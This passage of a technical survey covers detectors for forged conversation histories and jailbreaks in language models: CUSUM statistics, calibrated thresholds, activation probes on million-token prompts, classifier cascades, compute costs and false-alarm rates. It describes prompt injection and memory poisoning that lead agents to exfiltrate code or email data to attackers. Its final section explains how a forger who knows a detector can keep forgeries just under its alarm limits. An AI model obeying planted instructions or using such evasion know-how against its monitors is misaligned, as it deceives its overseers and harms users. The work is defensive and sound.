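Using only the benign average as the baseline is a weakness. Yan and colleagues cite Moustakides' proof that CUSUM is optimal, but that proof requires log-likelihood ratios. This baseline also leaves no slack, so the total tends to rise by chance in long benign conversations, as it does in CPD Online. Conversations in XGuard-Train have only about five turns, too few to show the effect.

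The false-positive rates may also be too optimistic. GPT-4o wrote all the benign conversations, on the same topics as the attacks. Matching the topics prevents the detector from relying only on dangerous subjects, but the tests on LMSYS-Chat-1M show how badly a detector can fail when moved from generated chats to real ones. All the results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Like LLaMA Guard, a risk score trained to predict harmful replies would miss forgeries that contain nothing harmful.

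### A threshold with a guaranteed detection rate

Neither detector guarantees how many attacks it will catch. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers such a guarantee without adding up scores. Its system scores the conversation at every turn and ends it the first time a score crosses a threshold. The scores come from existing jailbreak classifiers and from a turn's distance from the five nearest turns in a benign collection.

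To set the threshold, the operator needs a collection of attacks, each labeled with the turn at which it succeeds. With n attacks and a target rate γ, the threshold must stop at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. For 60 attacks and a target of 90%, that is 54.9, so it must stop 55. The chance of stopping the next attack in time is then at least 90%, if it comes from the same source as the other 60. This chance is an average over possible collections as well as new attacks, so an unlucky collection can give a lower rate.

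The guarantee limits missed attacks but not false alarms. It holds for any score, even a useless one, which would meet the target by ending nearly every conversation. When the researchers allowed 5% of benign conversations to end wrongly, the system missed 4% to 10% of attacks by automated attackers and 20% of attacks based on human-written prompts. In some tests with attack strategies missing from the calibration set, the detection rate fell below the guaranteed level.

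An operator could calibrate a detector of forged turns in the same way, using a few dozen labelled forgeries. The condition about the source would be hard to meet, since a real forger has no reason to write like the people who made the calibration set.

### When there is something to add up

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, examined when accumulation can help. An AI agent reads files and tool outputs, some of which contain planted instructions. The attacker plants several mild instructions instead of one blatant command, and each scores below the alarm level of 0.50. The detector subtracts a baseline of about 0.43, the median score of benign messages, from each score and runs a CUSUM over the results.

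Four planted messages that score 0.48 add 0.05 each, for a total of 0.20. Messages that score 0.41 contribute −0.02 each, so the total stays at zero however many there are. Ordinary messages in between can also reduce the total. If a message scoring 0.40 separates each of the four at 0.48 from the next, the total reaches only 0.11. Accumulation can therefore help only with scores between 0.43 and 0.50, because lower scores don't raise the total and higher ones would trigger the single-message alarm.

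Corll's attack generator had no access to the detector. It adjusted each planted message until a different model gave it a low score, and another model confirmed that the message still contained a real instruction. For comparison, Corll planted the same number of harmless insertions in other sessions. The selected sessions tended to have high scores even before the insertions, so the main measure is how much the planted text raised the CUSUM's maximum.

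The method had some success when the instructions told the agent to copy a code repository to the attacker's server. The increase separated four attacks from six controls with an AUROC of 0.708. The highest single score had an AUROC of 0.417, which suggests that the signal accumulated across messages rather than coming from one conspicuous message.

With so few sessions, the evidence is weak. An AUC of 0.708 means the attack had the larger increase in 17 of the 24 possible pairs. If the planted instructions had made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about 18% of the time. Corll presents the figure as descriptive, not as a statistically established effect. More runs would not help much, because the four attacks came from only three tasks, and running several models on the same tasks doesn't produce independent evidence.

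On other actions, such as downloading files, the AUC was 0.167. None of the three attacks that passed the checks added anything to the total. Their planted messages scored at most 0.431, while the harmless insertions scored roughly 0.42 to 0.45. The underlying detector gave almost every message in these sessions about the same score, and no baseline between 0.25 and 0.50 gave the attacks a higher total than the harmless insertions. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a weak margin but cannot create one.

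The arithmetic supports this conclusion more firmly than the small experiment does. A sum of scores can separate two groups of otherwise similar messages only if the individual scores differ on average. This limit applies to sums of separate scores, but a network that processes the turns in order, like the one in SafeDream, can also use patterns that no single turn contains.

### A history forged all at once

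A forger can invent a whole conversation in which the model appears to change its position gradually. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed prewritten conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. They tracked a direction in its activations that normally separates true answers from false ones. After a few turns about whether the model was conscious, the true and false answers to questions on that subject had swapped sides along that direction.

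Repeating the consciousness conversation with replies that Gemma really wrote produced a similar change. An invented history of gradual persuasion may therefore produce much the same path as a real one. A detector trained on gradual attacks might flag the invented history, but it would flag the genuine one too. The evidence covers only a handful of conversations and movement along one direction, not total path length.

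If the forger inserts only one turn into a genuine conversation, the detector has no signal to accumulate across turns. Corll's first experiment used nine attacks that concentrated their signal in a single turn. The CUSUM total had an AUC of 0.858 and the highest single score had 0.828, a difference that could be due to chance. Early warning also loses its value, because the forged turn is already in the transcript when the detector first receives it.

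A single forged turn may instead leave a sharp boundary on each side. Suppose that consecutive genuine turns lie 5 units apart in activation space and that a forged turn lies 12 units from both its neighbours. The path length, which is the sum of the distances between consecutive turns, is 30 for a genuine conversation of seven turns and 44 if the middle turn is forged. But a genuine conversation of ten turns has a path length of 45, so a detector should use the largest step between turns, which is 12 with the forgery and 5 without it.

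Kulkarni's drift feature measures such steps, but only between the ends of user messages. By that point the model has read both the forged reply and the user's next message, which could blur the step. A detector of forged turns would also need to record activations at the end of each assistant turn. It could also use the turns after the suspect one, which a detector doesn't have during a live conversation.

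*DialFork* (2026) describes a simple rule for finding a boundary in a dialogue. The rule groups turns into types, estimates how likely each type is to follow the previous one, and computes each turn's surprisal from that probability. It then flags the first turn whose surprisal exceeds the previous turn's by more than a threshold. The paper tests the rule on dialogues that depart from the expected procedure, not on forgeries.

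Genuine conversations have sharp boundaries too. Lampinen and colleagues scripted an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, and the model's activations swung back and forth as it took each side. A user who asks for role-play, or who changes the subject or language, could cause similar jumps. Experiments with generated text may also make boundaries look sharper than they are. In Kulkarni's synthetic attacks, peak drift was 2 to 14 times as large as in benign chats, but in real attacks it was only 1.3 to 1.9 times.

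Adding up evidence across turns could still help when a forger inserts several short replies, if the evidence is about who wrote them instead of whether they are harmful. The detector can measure this with the likelihood ratio between a candidate writer and the model. For a conversation with twenty assistant turns, the threshold on the logarithm of this ratio was 9.9. A forged reply that adds 3 would not raise an alarm alone, but four in a row add 12 if the total carries over from one assistant turn to the next.

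Carrying the total over doesn't weaken the false-alarm bound, because the threshold of 9.9 already allows for twenty tests of any length, one starting at each assistant turn. Genuine replies between the forged ones lower the total, so the gain is largest when the forged replies are close together. Nobody seems to have tested this on forged turns. Corll's limit also applies. If the forger has the same model write every reply, each reply lowers the total on average, so more replies make detection less likely.

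## Monitoring very long prompts

Most experiments described so far used texts of at most a few thousand tokens. Google's Gemini models accept about a million, enough for several code repositories. A forged reply of 100 tokens is one ten-thousandth of a history that long. A detector has to find it without flagging any genuine text, and at a cost the operator will accept.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, worked on both problems at Google DeepMind. Their probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The researchers did not test forged histories, but any detector that scores each token has to combine the scores.

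### Combining a million scores

The simplest way to combine token scores is to average them. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. If the prompt is 200 tokens long, the average is 2. If it is 900,000 tokens long, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues encountered this problem at Anthropic when screening prompts for requests about biological weapons, as described in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried.

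An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others. If each harmful token in the example has 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage has 99% of the total weight in the short prompt, and the weighted average is 4.96. The long prompt has 899,900 other tokens, so the passage's share falls to 1.6% and the average falls to −0.90.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the standard attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks. It fired too rarely, as the example would suggest, although they write that attention probes fire too often on long prompts.

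Other rules look for the strongest evidence in any one place:

- An *exponential moving average* adds half of the newest score to half of the previous average, and the prompt's score is the highest value the average reaches. The last four tokens have 94% of the weight.
- *Per-head maxima* use several learned scoring rules, called heads. The probe finds the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up those scores.
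- The *maximum of rolling means* takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one.

None of these methods dilutes the score of a short passage, but all of them are more likely to raise a false alarm as the prompt gets longer. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score, such a token will appear in 0.02% of 200-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts. Rolling means reduce the problem by averaging a stray token with its neighbours, although that token may also have most of the weight in its window.

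### Error rates on long prompts

The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues made them by combining real coding requests with public code repositories. For the attacks, they put a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end or just before the last repository. Except where the table shows otherwise, they trained the probes only on short prompts and set the thresholds on short prompts too.

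| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0% | 87.9% |
| Exponential moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Per-head maxima | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Per-head maxima, twenty heads | 82.1% | 0% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% |

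Rolling means gave the best balance among these probes trained on short prompts. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash is less certain because the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The percentages fit a test of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts. On those counts, the rolling-means probe missed 7 attacks and flagged 10 harmless prompts, while Flash missed 14 attacks and flagged 6 harmless prompts.

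Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for the full set of long prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out during training. To train a probe on forged histories this way, someone would also first have to assemble a large collection of long, realistic forgeries.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for new probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The final design flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts and missed 4.8% of attacks. They trained it only on short prompts, but the search used some long ones to choose between designs.

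The probes could handle long prompts but were still unreliable on conversations. The rolling-means probe missed 26% of the attacks in synthetic multi-turn conversations and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. This may be partly because the training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks. Forged replies may be harder to detect than requests for cyberattacks, because they would usually sit among genuine replies on the same subject, while a request for a cyberattack stands out from the code around it.

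### How these rules relate to CUSUM

A CUSUM also searches for the strongest evidence in any one place, but it doesn't fix the length of the passage in advance. With slack k and threshold h, it raises an alarm when some passage of m tokens has an average score of at least

k + h/m

With a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, the CUSUM flags a ten-token passage if its scores average at least 1.5, but a 100-token passage needs an average of only 0.6. A rule that flags any ten-token window averaging at least 1.5 would catch the same ten-token passage but miss 100 tokens that each score 0.7, which would raise the CUSUM to 20. A fluent forged reply is more likely to resemble the longer passage, with weak evidence at every token. The moving average would also miss the longer passage, because it gives almost no weight to tokens more than a few positions back.

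Kramár and colleagues did not try a CUSUM on their probe scores, which would need a slack above the average score of genuine text.

With the likelihood ratio between two candidate writers, detecting a forgery takes only a few more tokens in a much longer text. The threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 0.001 is 14.5 for a text of 2,000 tokens and 20.7 for a million. If a forged reply adds 0.3 per token to the statistic, detection takes about 48 tokens in the shorter text and 69 in the longer one. Probe scores and entropies have no such bound on false alarms, so an operator would have to set their thresholds using genuine histories of similar length.

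### The cost of a token statistic

All of these rules take little compute to run. A CUSUM needs one update per token. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can also process a text one token at a time, storing only two numbers per head. Producing the scores takes the most compute.

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. To compute entropy, it must also convert the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes 2 × 8,192 × 128,000, or about 2.1 billion operations, which is 1.5% of 140 billion. Surprisal takes the same amount of computation, because the probability of one token depends on the scores of all the others.

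The table compares this with other detectors. It assumes a model with 80 layers and a detector that scores every token.

| Calculation | Operations per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 16,000 | 0.00001% |
| Linear probe on all layers | 1.3 million | 0.001% |
| Mahalanobis distance on one layer | 134 million | 0.1% |
| Entropy or surprisal | 2.1 billion | 1.5% |
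| Second model with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 5.7% |
| Second model with 70 billion parameters | 140 billion | 100% |

These figures exclude attention to earlier tokens, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. If every layer attends to the whole text, attention averages about 1.3 trillion operations per token for a million-token prompt, and entropy's share of the computation falls to about 0.14%.

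Research software often computes output probabilities at every input position, so a detector such as CPD Online can get entropies with little extra computation. Software for serving models to customers often skips this step. The developer raulchen explains in a change to one open-source project that a model needs only the last input token's output to begin its reply. *Reducing memory usage*, a change to the widely used Transformers library, likewise removed unneeded output calculations. An operator who wants entropies has to turn the calculation back on and accept the 1.5% overhead.

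Memory is a bigger constraint. At four bytes per number, the output scores for a million tokens would take up 512 gigabytes, so the software has to process them in batches. A batch of 1,000 tokens takes up about half a gigabyte, and the software can discard its scores after computing the entropy and surprisal of each token. Those values take up only 8 megabytes for the whole prompt.

Operators also need to check which probabilities the software returns. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, returns log-probabilities computed before temperature and other sampling adjustments. A likelihood test needs the adjusted values, which operators can get by changing a setting.

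### Saving the detector's state with the cache

Servers avoid reprocessing the whole history at every request by caching the model's intermediate results for the *prefix*, the opening part of the text that hasn't changed since an earlier request. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the program divides a text into blocks and identifies each one by a hash of its tokens and the previous block's hash, so editing a word in the first block changes every block's hash. Anthropic also requires an exact match and recomputes everything from the change onward.

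A detector has to follow the same rule, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it. It can save its state under the same hash as the model's results. For a CUSUM, the state is the running total and the position where the total was last zero. Rolling means also need the last nine scores and their weights. An edit that invalidates cached blocks also invalidates the saved states, so the model and the detector both restart from the last unchanged block.

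Without a saved state, the detector has to reread the conversation from the beginning at every turn. Suppose each of twenty turns adds 1,000 tokens. With a cache, the server processes 20,000 input tokens. If it rereads the whole history each time, it processes 210,000. vLLM does this when a client requests the log-probabilities of input tokens, because it then ignores the cache. An operator who collects surprisal this way could use ten times the usual computation to read the conversation, instead of an extra 1.5%.

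A failed cache match could in principle reveal an edit, but a cache is a poor substitute for a stored hash of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, cached prefixes last five minutes by default, so a match can also fail because the user paused for longer than that.

### Rereading the history with a second model

A second model needs its own cache to avoid rereading the history at every turn. In the twenty-turn example, a model with 4 billion parameters adds 5.7% to the compute used to read the conversation if it has a cache, and 60% if it doesn't.

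Developers who pay for the second model by the token face a similar choice. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*, which covers Claude models, lists a 90% discount for reading cached tokens and a 25% surcharge for storing them. With caching, reading the twenty turns costs as much as 44,000 tokens at the normal price, compared with 210,000 without it. Asking the main model whether it wrote its earlier replies avoids much of this cost, because the question comes at the end of the same text and the model can reuse its existing cache.

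Another approach is to process each turn separately. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, use a small language model to encode each message and a second network to compare the encodings. Encoding 24 messages of 256 tokens separately involves about 1.6 million pairs of tokens per layer, compared with 38 million for encoding the whole conversation at once. An edit to an early message would also take little compute to handle, since the encodings of the other messages don't depend on it.

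The detector caught 92.1% of jailbreak conversations and flagged 2.8% of safe ones. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a classifier on the same data, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a plain average of the encodings and a linear classifier, the detection rate fell to 75.6%. They attribute the drop to dilution, so averaging is also a problem at the level of whole turns.

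The study provides little evidence about very long histories, despite its title. The conversations averaged about 1,962 tokens, and the detector cut each message to 256 tokens and kept only the last 24 messages. A forger could avoid detection by placing a false promise before those 24 messages or past the cutoff in a long reply. Encoding messages separately also loses the context that a likelihood test needs.

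### Cascades

CPD Online and LLaMA Guard formed a *cascade*, in which a cheap detector selects the texts that a more expensive model then checks. If the cheap detector selects a fraction f of the traffic, then

total cost = cost of the cheap detector + f × cost of the second model

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe classifies clear cases by itself, and prompts with scores between two thresholds go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a slightly lower weighted error across all their test sets than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost.

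The error bars overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade matched Flash. The cost figure also doesn't fit easily with the share of prompts that the probe passed on, which Kramár and colleagues give as 8% in one place and 3% in another. If every prompt cost the same, the cascade would cost about one twelfth or one thirty-third as much as sending every prompt to Flash. The prompts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average.

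Anthropic uses a cascade to protect Claude from jailbreaks. Its original classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the cascade adds about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every exchange and smooths the scores with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The final score combines the probe's and the classifier's scores because the two tend to make different mistakes.

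The drawback, as *Exstill* (2026) points out, is that the stronger classifier receives only what the lightweight one flags. For forged histories, the first stage could be a CUSUM on surprisal and the second a likelihood comparison with several candidate writers. The comparison might detect a fluent forged reply, but it would not run if the CUSUM failed to flag that reply.

Long histories also make the savings smaller than the share of flagged conversations suggests, because they trigger false alarms more often and the second model has to read them from the beginning. If a detector flags 5% of conversations and those conversations are ten times as long as average, the second model reads half of all the text.

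## False alarms at realistic attack rates

If forged histories are rare, a detector with a low false-positive rate can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. The table gives one result for each of the eight approaches covered so far.

| Detector | Tested on | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | Access needed | Forged histories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giovanny and colleagues: hash of the history | Edited stored messages | 100% | 0 of 600 sessions | A stored hash that the forger can't replace | Yes |
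| Wang and colleagues: asking Claude Opus 4.5 | Invented past turns | 9% | 0% | Ability to message the model | Yes |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues: CUSUM on entropy | Adversarial suffixes | About 84% | About 22% | Token probabilities | No |
| Likelihood ratio of two candidate writers | No experiment yet | Unknown | At most 0.1% in theory | Token probabilities and sampling settings | No |
| Gupta and Tembey: best activation signal for each model | Planted instructions | AUROC 0.84 and 0.94 | Depends on the threshold | Activations | No |
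| Chen and colleagues: best density score | Harmful text | 62% | 5% | Activations | No |
| Kulkarni: activations and their path | Gradual steering | 89.4% | 2.4% | Activations | No |
| Kramár and colleagues: maximum of rolling means | Cyberattack requests in long prompts | 97% | 1.2% | Activations | No |

Only the first two rows involve forged histories, and the researchers made those forgeries themselves. The rows are not a ranking, because the studies used different texts and chose their thresholds differently. For example, Chen and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 5%, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold with the highest F1.

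### The share of alarms that are true

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is forged, and a detector has Kulkarni's overall detection rate of 89.4% and false positive rate of 2.4%. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are forged, and the detector catches about 89 of them. It also flags about 2,398 of the 99,900 genuine conversations. Only 89 of the 2,487 alarms, or 3.6%, are true. If one conversation in 10,000 is forged, the share of true alarms falls to 0.37%.

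For a detection rate d, a false-positive rate f and an attack rate π, the formula is

share of alarms that are true = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

The next table applies it to four of the detectors, on the unproven assumption that each works equally well on forged histories.

| Detector | 1 in 100 forged | 1 in 1,000 forged | 1 in 10,000 forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on entropy | 3.7% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
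| Best density score | 11% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Activations and their path | 27% | 3.6% | 0.37% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 45% | 7.5% | 0.80% |

Even these figures may be too favourable. On the real chats in Kulkarni's test set, the detector caught 55.3% of attacks and flagged 5.4% of benign conversations. At those rates, if one conversation in 1,000 were forged, about 1% of alarms would be correct.

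For half the alarms to be true, the detector must flag as many forged conversations as genuine ones. That requires

f = dπ / (1 − π)

which is very close to the detection rate times the attack rate. With 89.4% detection, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.09% if one conversation in 1,000 is forged, and to about 0.009% if one in 10,000 is. The first of these is 27 times lower than Kulkarni's 2.4%, and the second is 268 times lower.

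When forgeries are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are true. At one forgery per 1,000 conversations, a detector that caught every forgery but still flagged 2.4% of genuine conversations would raise that share only from 3.6% to 4.0%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 6.9%. An operator choosing a threshold for rare attacks should therefore accept many missed forgeries in return for fewer false alarms.

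The attack rate is a guess, since there seem to be no published figures on how often people forge histories. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the attack rate in their test stream at 4.2% because toxic and unsafe inputs make up roughly 3% to 10% of large deployment logs. Those figures count unsafe content, so they are weak evidence of how common forgery is. The assumed rate greatly affects the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. In that stream, 77% of the prompts flagged by the first version of LLaMA Guard were attacks, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. With the same error rates and one attack in 1,000 prompts, only about 7% of flagged prompts would be attacks.

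### A detector that flagged ordinary work

A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless examples the researchers chose. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) shows how misleading the rate can be as a result. It studies AI agents that save facts for later sessions, not forged conversation histories. An attacker plants a document that leads the agent to save a malicious rule. In a later session, the agent recalls the rule and emails information to the attacker.

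Leong's detector uses only features of the agent's tool-call log, such as the number of lookups and the order of lookups and emails. It separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99 and missed 1.6% of the successful ones. But every session in that test contained an attack, so the test did not measure how often the detector raises false alarms on attack-free sessions.

Leong then ran 13 models through 4,160 ordinary sessions, in which the agent could look up facts such as meeting times and project deadlines before emailing its own team. The detector flagged 24.7% of sessions when the lookup was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. With 200 extra sessions from another model included, it flagged all 1,713 sessions in which the agent recalled a fact and then sent a message, and none of the other 2,647. It had learned to recognise a step that both the attack and ordinary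 work require. If one session in 100 were under attack, fewer than 4% of alarms would be true, even at the lower false-positive rate.

The false-positive rate also varied with the model and its tools. Some models checked their memory before nearly every email, and the detector flagged 76% to 100% of their sessions. Others, including GPT-4.1, emailed without checking and were never flagged. When GPT-4.1 had a search tool instead of exact lookups, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. An operator who changes only a tool could therefore see false alarms jump.

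Leong tried to fix the detector by adding a rule that it could raise an alarm only when the recipient was outside the organisation. This worked on the first set of harmless sessions, where every email was internal. On a new set of 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors, the detector with the added rule flagged 58. Leong has since withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

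Detectors of forged histories could make the same mistake. An inserted assistant turn usually contains text the model didn't write, but so does a developer's worked example. Suppose 5% of a provider's conversations contain such legitimate text and another 0.1% are forged. A detector that perfectly identified text the model didn't write would flag both groups, and only about 2% of the conversations it flagged would be forged.

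### What zero false alarms can show

If a detector flags a share f of genuine conversations, the chance that it flags none of n independent ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so zero false alarms in n genuine conversations rule out, with 95% confidence, only false-alarm rates above roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

Giovanny and colleagues' hash check raised no false alarms in 600 sessions, from which they calculate an upper limit of 0.5% on its false-alarm rate. At that limit, if one conversation in 1,000 were forged, only one alarm in six would be true. A better reason to trust the check is that identical text always produces an identical hash, a guarantee that statistical detectors lack.

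Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had no false alarms, but with one genuine conversation for each of its 652 questions, the actual rate could still be as high as about 0.46%. At that rate, with 9% of forged past turns detected and one forgery in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be correct.

A test can also include too few genuine conversations to show that a detector meets the target of half its alarms being true. For a detector that catches 89.4% of forgeries, even with no false alarms, the test would need about 3,400 genuine conversations if one conversation in 1,000 is forged in actual use, and about 34,000 if one in 10,000 is.

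Those conversations also have to be independent. Leong's study tested whether successful attacks ever skip the memory lookup. In one set of 62 successful attacks, none skipped it, which would limit the true rate to about 5.8% if the attacks were independent. But they came from only 33 scenarios, and repeated runs of a scenario tended to go the same way. Counting scenarios instead, as the study does, raises the limit to 10.4%. Likewise, 3,400 conversations from one company's refund assistant would provide much less evidence than 3,400 from different applications.

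### Long conversations

Suppose a detector that scores every token raises one false alarm per million tokens on average. If these alarms occur at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a genuine conversation of N tokens is

1 − e^(−N/1,000,000)

This is about 0.1% for 1,000 tokens, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million.

A few long conversations can therefore produce a large share of the false alarms. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 genuine conversations have 1,000 tokens each and the other ten have 100,000 each. The detector will flag about one from each group on average, so 1% of the conversations account for half of the false alarms. The average false-positive rate over all 1,000 would be about 0.2%, which would mislead someone who uses the model for long coding sessions, because the rate for the 100,000-token conversations is about 10%.

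If the detector uses a likelihood ratio, the operator can correct for conversation length by raising the threshold on the log ratio by ln 10, or about 2.3, for every tenfold increase in length.

The likelihood test is therefore the only statistical method in the first table that could, in theory, be designed to meet the 0.09% target. This requires the operator to recover the probabilities the model used when it wrote the genuine replies.

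### Who would be flagged most often

False alarms are unlikely to affect all users equally. People who write in less common languages are at particular risk, because the detector's baseline or trusted examples may contain little text like theirs. Kulkarni used only English conversations from the collection of real chats, so the resulting false-positive rate doesn't apply to conversations in Finnish or Swahili.

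An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a very high rate for a small group. If 2% of genuine conversations are in languages where the detector flags 30%, and it flags 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 1.6%. That 2% of conversations accounts for 38% of the false alarms.

A developer's legitimate edit may appear in every conversation their application sends. If the application starts each chat with a greeting written by its owner, a detector that looks for assistant text the model didn't write could flag every user. The provider could let the developer register the greeting in advance. Conversation summaries are harder to register because each one is different.

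Frequent users also accumulate false alarms. At a rate of 2.4% per conversation, someone with 100 genuine conversations has about a 91% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Errors caused by a user's language or a developer's template aren't independent, so the detector will flag the same people repeatedly. An operator that suspends accounts after several alarms would then mostly suspend people because of how they write or build software.

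### What an alarm costs an innocent user

Blocking the conversation harms an innocent user the most. At Kulkarni's rates, and with one forged conversation in 1,000, an operator would block about 27 genuine conversations for every forged one. A customer asking about a refund would lose the conversation and might not know why.

Giovanny and colleagues measured false refusals by a filter against a related attack, in which the current message contains an order to accept a false premise. The filter answered every suspicious message with a fixed refusal. The models accepted the premise in only 2.4% of attack turns, but the filter also refused about a third of turns in ordinary conversations and every tested turn in harmless conversations with command-like wording. One of the text filters described earlier instead removed the formatting that made text look like a system notice and passed on the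 rest as ordinary data. It worked at least as well against the same attacks and flagged no harmless turns. The two filters used different triggers, so the milder response doesn't explain the whole difference.

The main drawback of a second check is that it delays the user, as in the cascades that operators already use for long prompts. Of the conversations it receives, 3.6% are forged, compared with 0.1% of all conversations. If it catches 90% of the forged ones and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones, about 63% of the final alarms are true. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If Finnish text triggers both, the second may clear only half of the false alarms, and only about 6% of the final alarms would be true. Comparing the transcript with the application's own records is a better second check than computing another statistic from the same text.

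Dropping the suspect turns keeps the conversation going but can damage it without the user noticing. Suppose the airline's assistant offered two flights and the customer replied, "The second one, please." If the operator removes the genuine offer, the history no longer shows which flight the customer means, and the model may guess. Giovanny and colleagues' hash check avoids this by restoring the last clean history, but this requires a trusted copy, which statistical detectors usually lack.

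Another test used a guard model that removed suspicious instructions from the current message instead of refusing the whole message. The model wrongly intervened in 4.5% of harmless turns with command-like wording and in none of the ordinary turns. It missed more than half of the attack turns.

If the operator asks the right person for confirmation, an innocent user only has to send one extra message. A visitor who forged an airline's refund promise in the browser will confirm it when asked, so the airline should check the booking record or ask a member of staff. If an intruder may have edited a customer's saved chat, the operator should ask the customer.

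The operator can also require confirmation only for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as paying a refund or sending a file. If 1% of conversations lead to such an action, the 2,398 false alarms per 100,000 conversations would cause only about 24 unnecessary confirmations. The operator would ignore or just log the other alarms, so a forged history could still influence ordinary replies.

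## Attackers who know the detector

Almost all the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not adapted to the detector. A forger who knows the operator's statistic and threshold can revise a forgery until it passes. The operator can then rely only on the limits that the statistic places on unflagged text.

### What an unflagged forgery can contain

The CUSUM alarm rule given earlier for long prompts also limits the forger. With slack k and threshold h, an unflagged passage of n tokens must have an average score below k + h/n, because each token adds its score minus k and the reset to zero can only raise the total. If k is 0.5 and h is 10, for example, an unflagged passage of 1,000 tokens must average less than 0.51. This limit follows from the alarm rule alone, so it holds however much the forger knows. But it never falls below the slack, so small deviations can continue through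 a long passage without raising an alarm. In the example, the scores can add up to almost 510, and the slack accounts for 500 of that.

Some forgeries stay within this limit even when the attacker doesn't try to. In G. and Lindsey's tests, replies by other models had an average entropy only 0.1 to 0.4 nats above that of a model's own replies. If an operator measured entropy relative to the model's own average and used a slack of 0.5 nats, a long conversation written by another model would usually pass.

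A test that checks each value separately allows even more undetected manipulation, because every value can sit just below the threshold. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compared such a test with a CUSUM for industrial sensors by calculating the largest lasting error that an attacker could cause without ever raising an alarm. For two sensors and a false-alarm rate of 1% to 10%, their formula gives an error 1.5 to 2.1 times as large under the single-value test as under the CUSUM, although they write "at least two times". In their simulation of a chemical reactor, the ratio was 1.28.

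An attacker who is willing to trigger a few alarms can do more damage than one who avoids them all. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) notes that attackers who trigger alarms no more often than normal can cause arbitrarily large errors unless the operator adds other checks. Someone forging a conversation history could hide in the same way if the operator ignores most alarms because most are false.

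Stricter false-alarm targets also let a patient attacker introduce a larger total shift before detection. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows the average gap between false alarms and uses it to choose a small enough shift. For a CUSUM tuned to the exact shift, with a gap of 10,000 observations, their formula gives a detection delay of about 5,600 observations for a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, compared with about 18 for a shift of one standard deviation. An invented history can contain 5,600 tokens, though few forged replies do. The largest total shift possible before detection grows with the square root of the gap, so making false alarms 100 times rarer allows about ten times as much.

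Manipulated sensor readings cause harm through the shift in their values, but the harm from a forged message depends on its meaning. A forged refund promise, for example, can be short and statistically ordinary. A limit on the average score is therefore useful only if forgeries that stay within the limit no longer work, and no study seems to have tested this.

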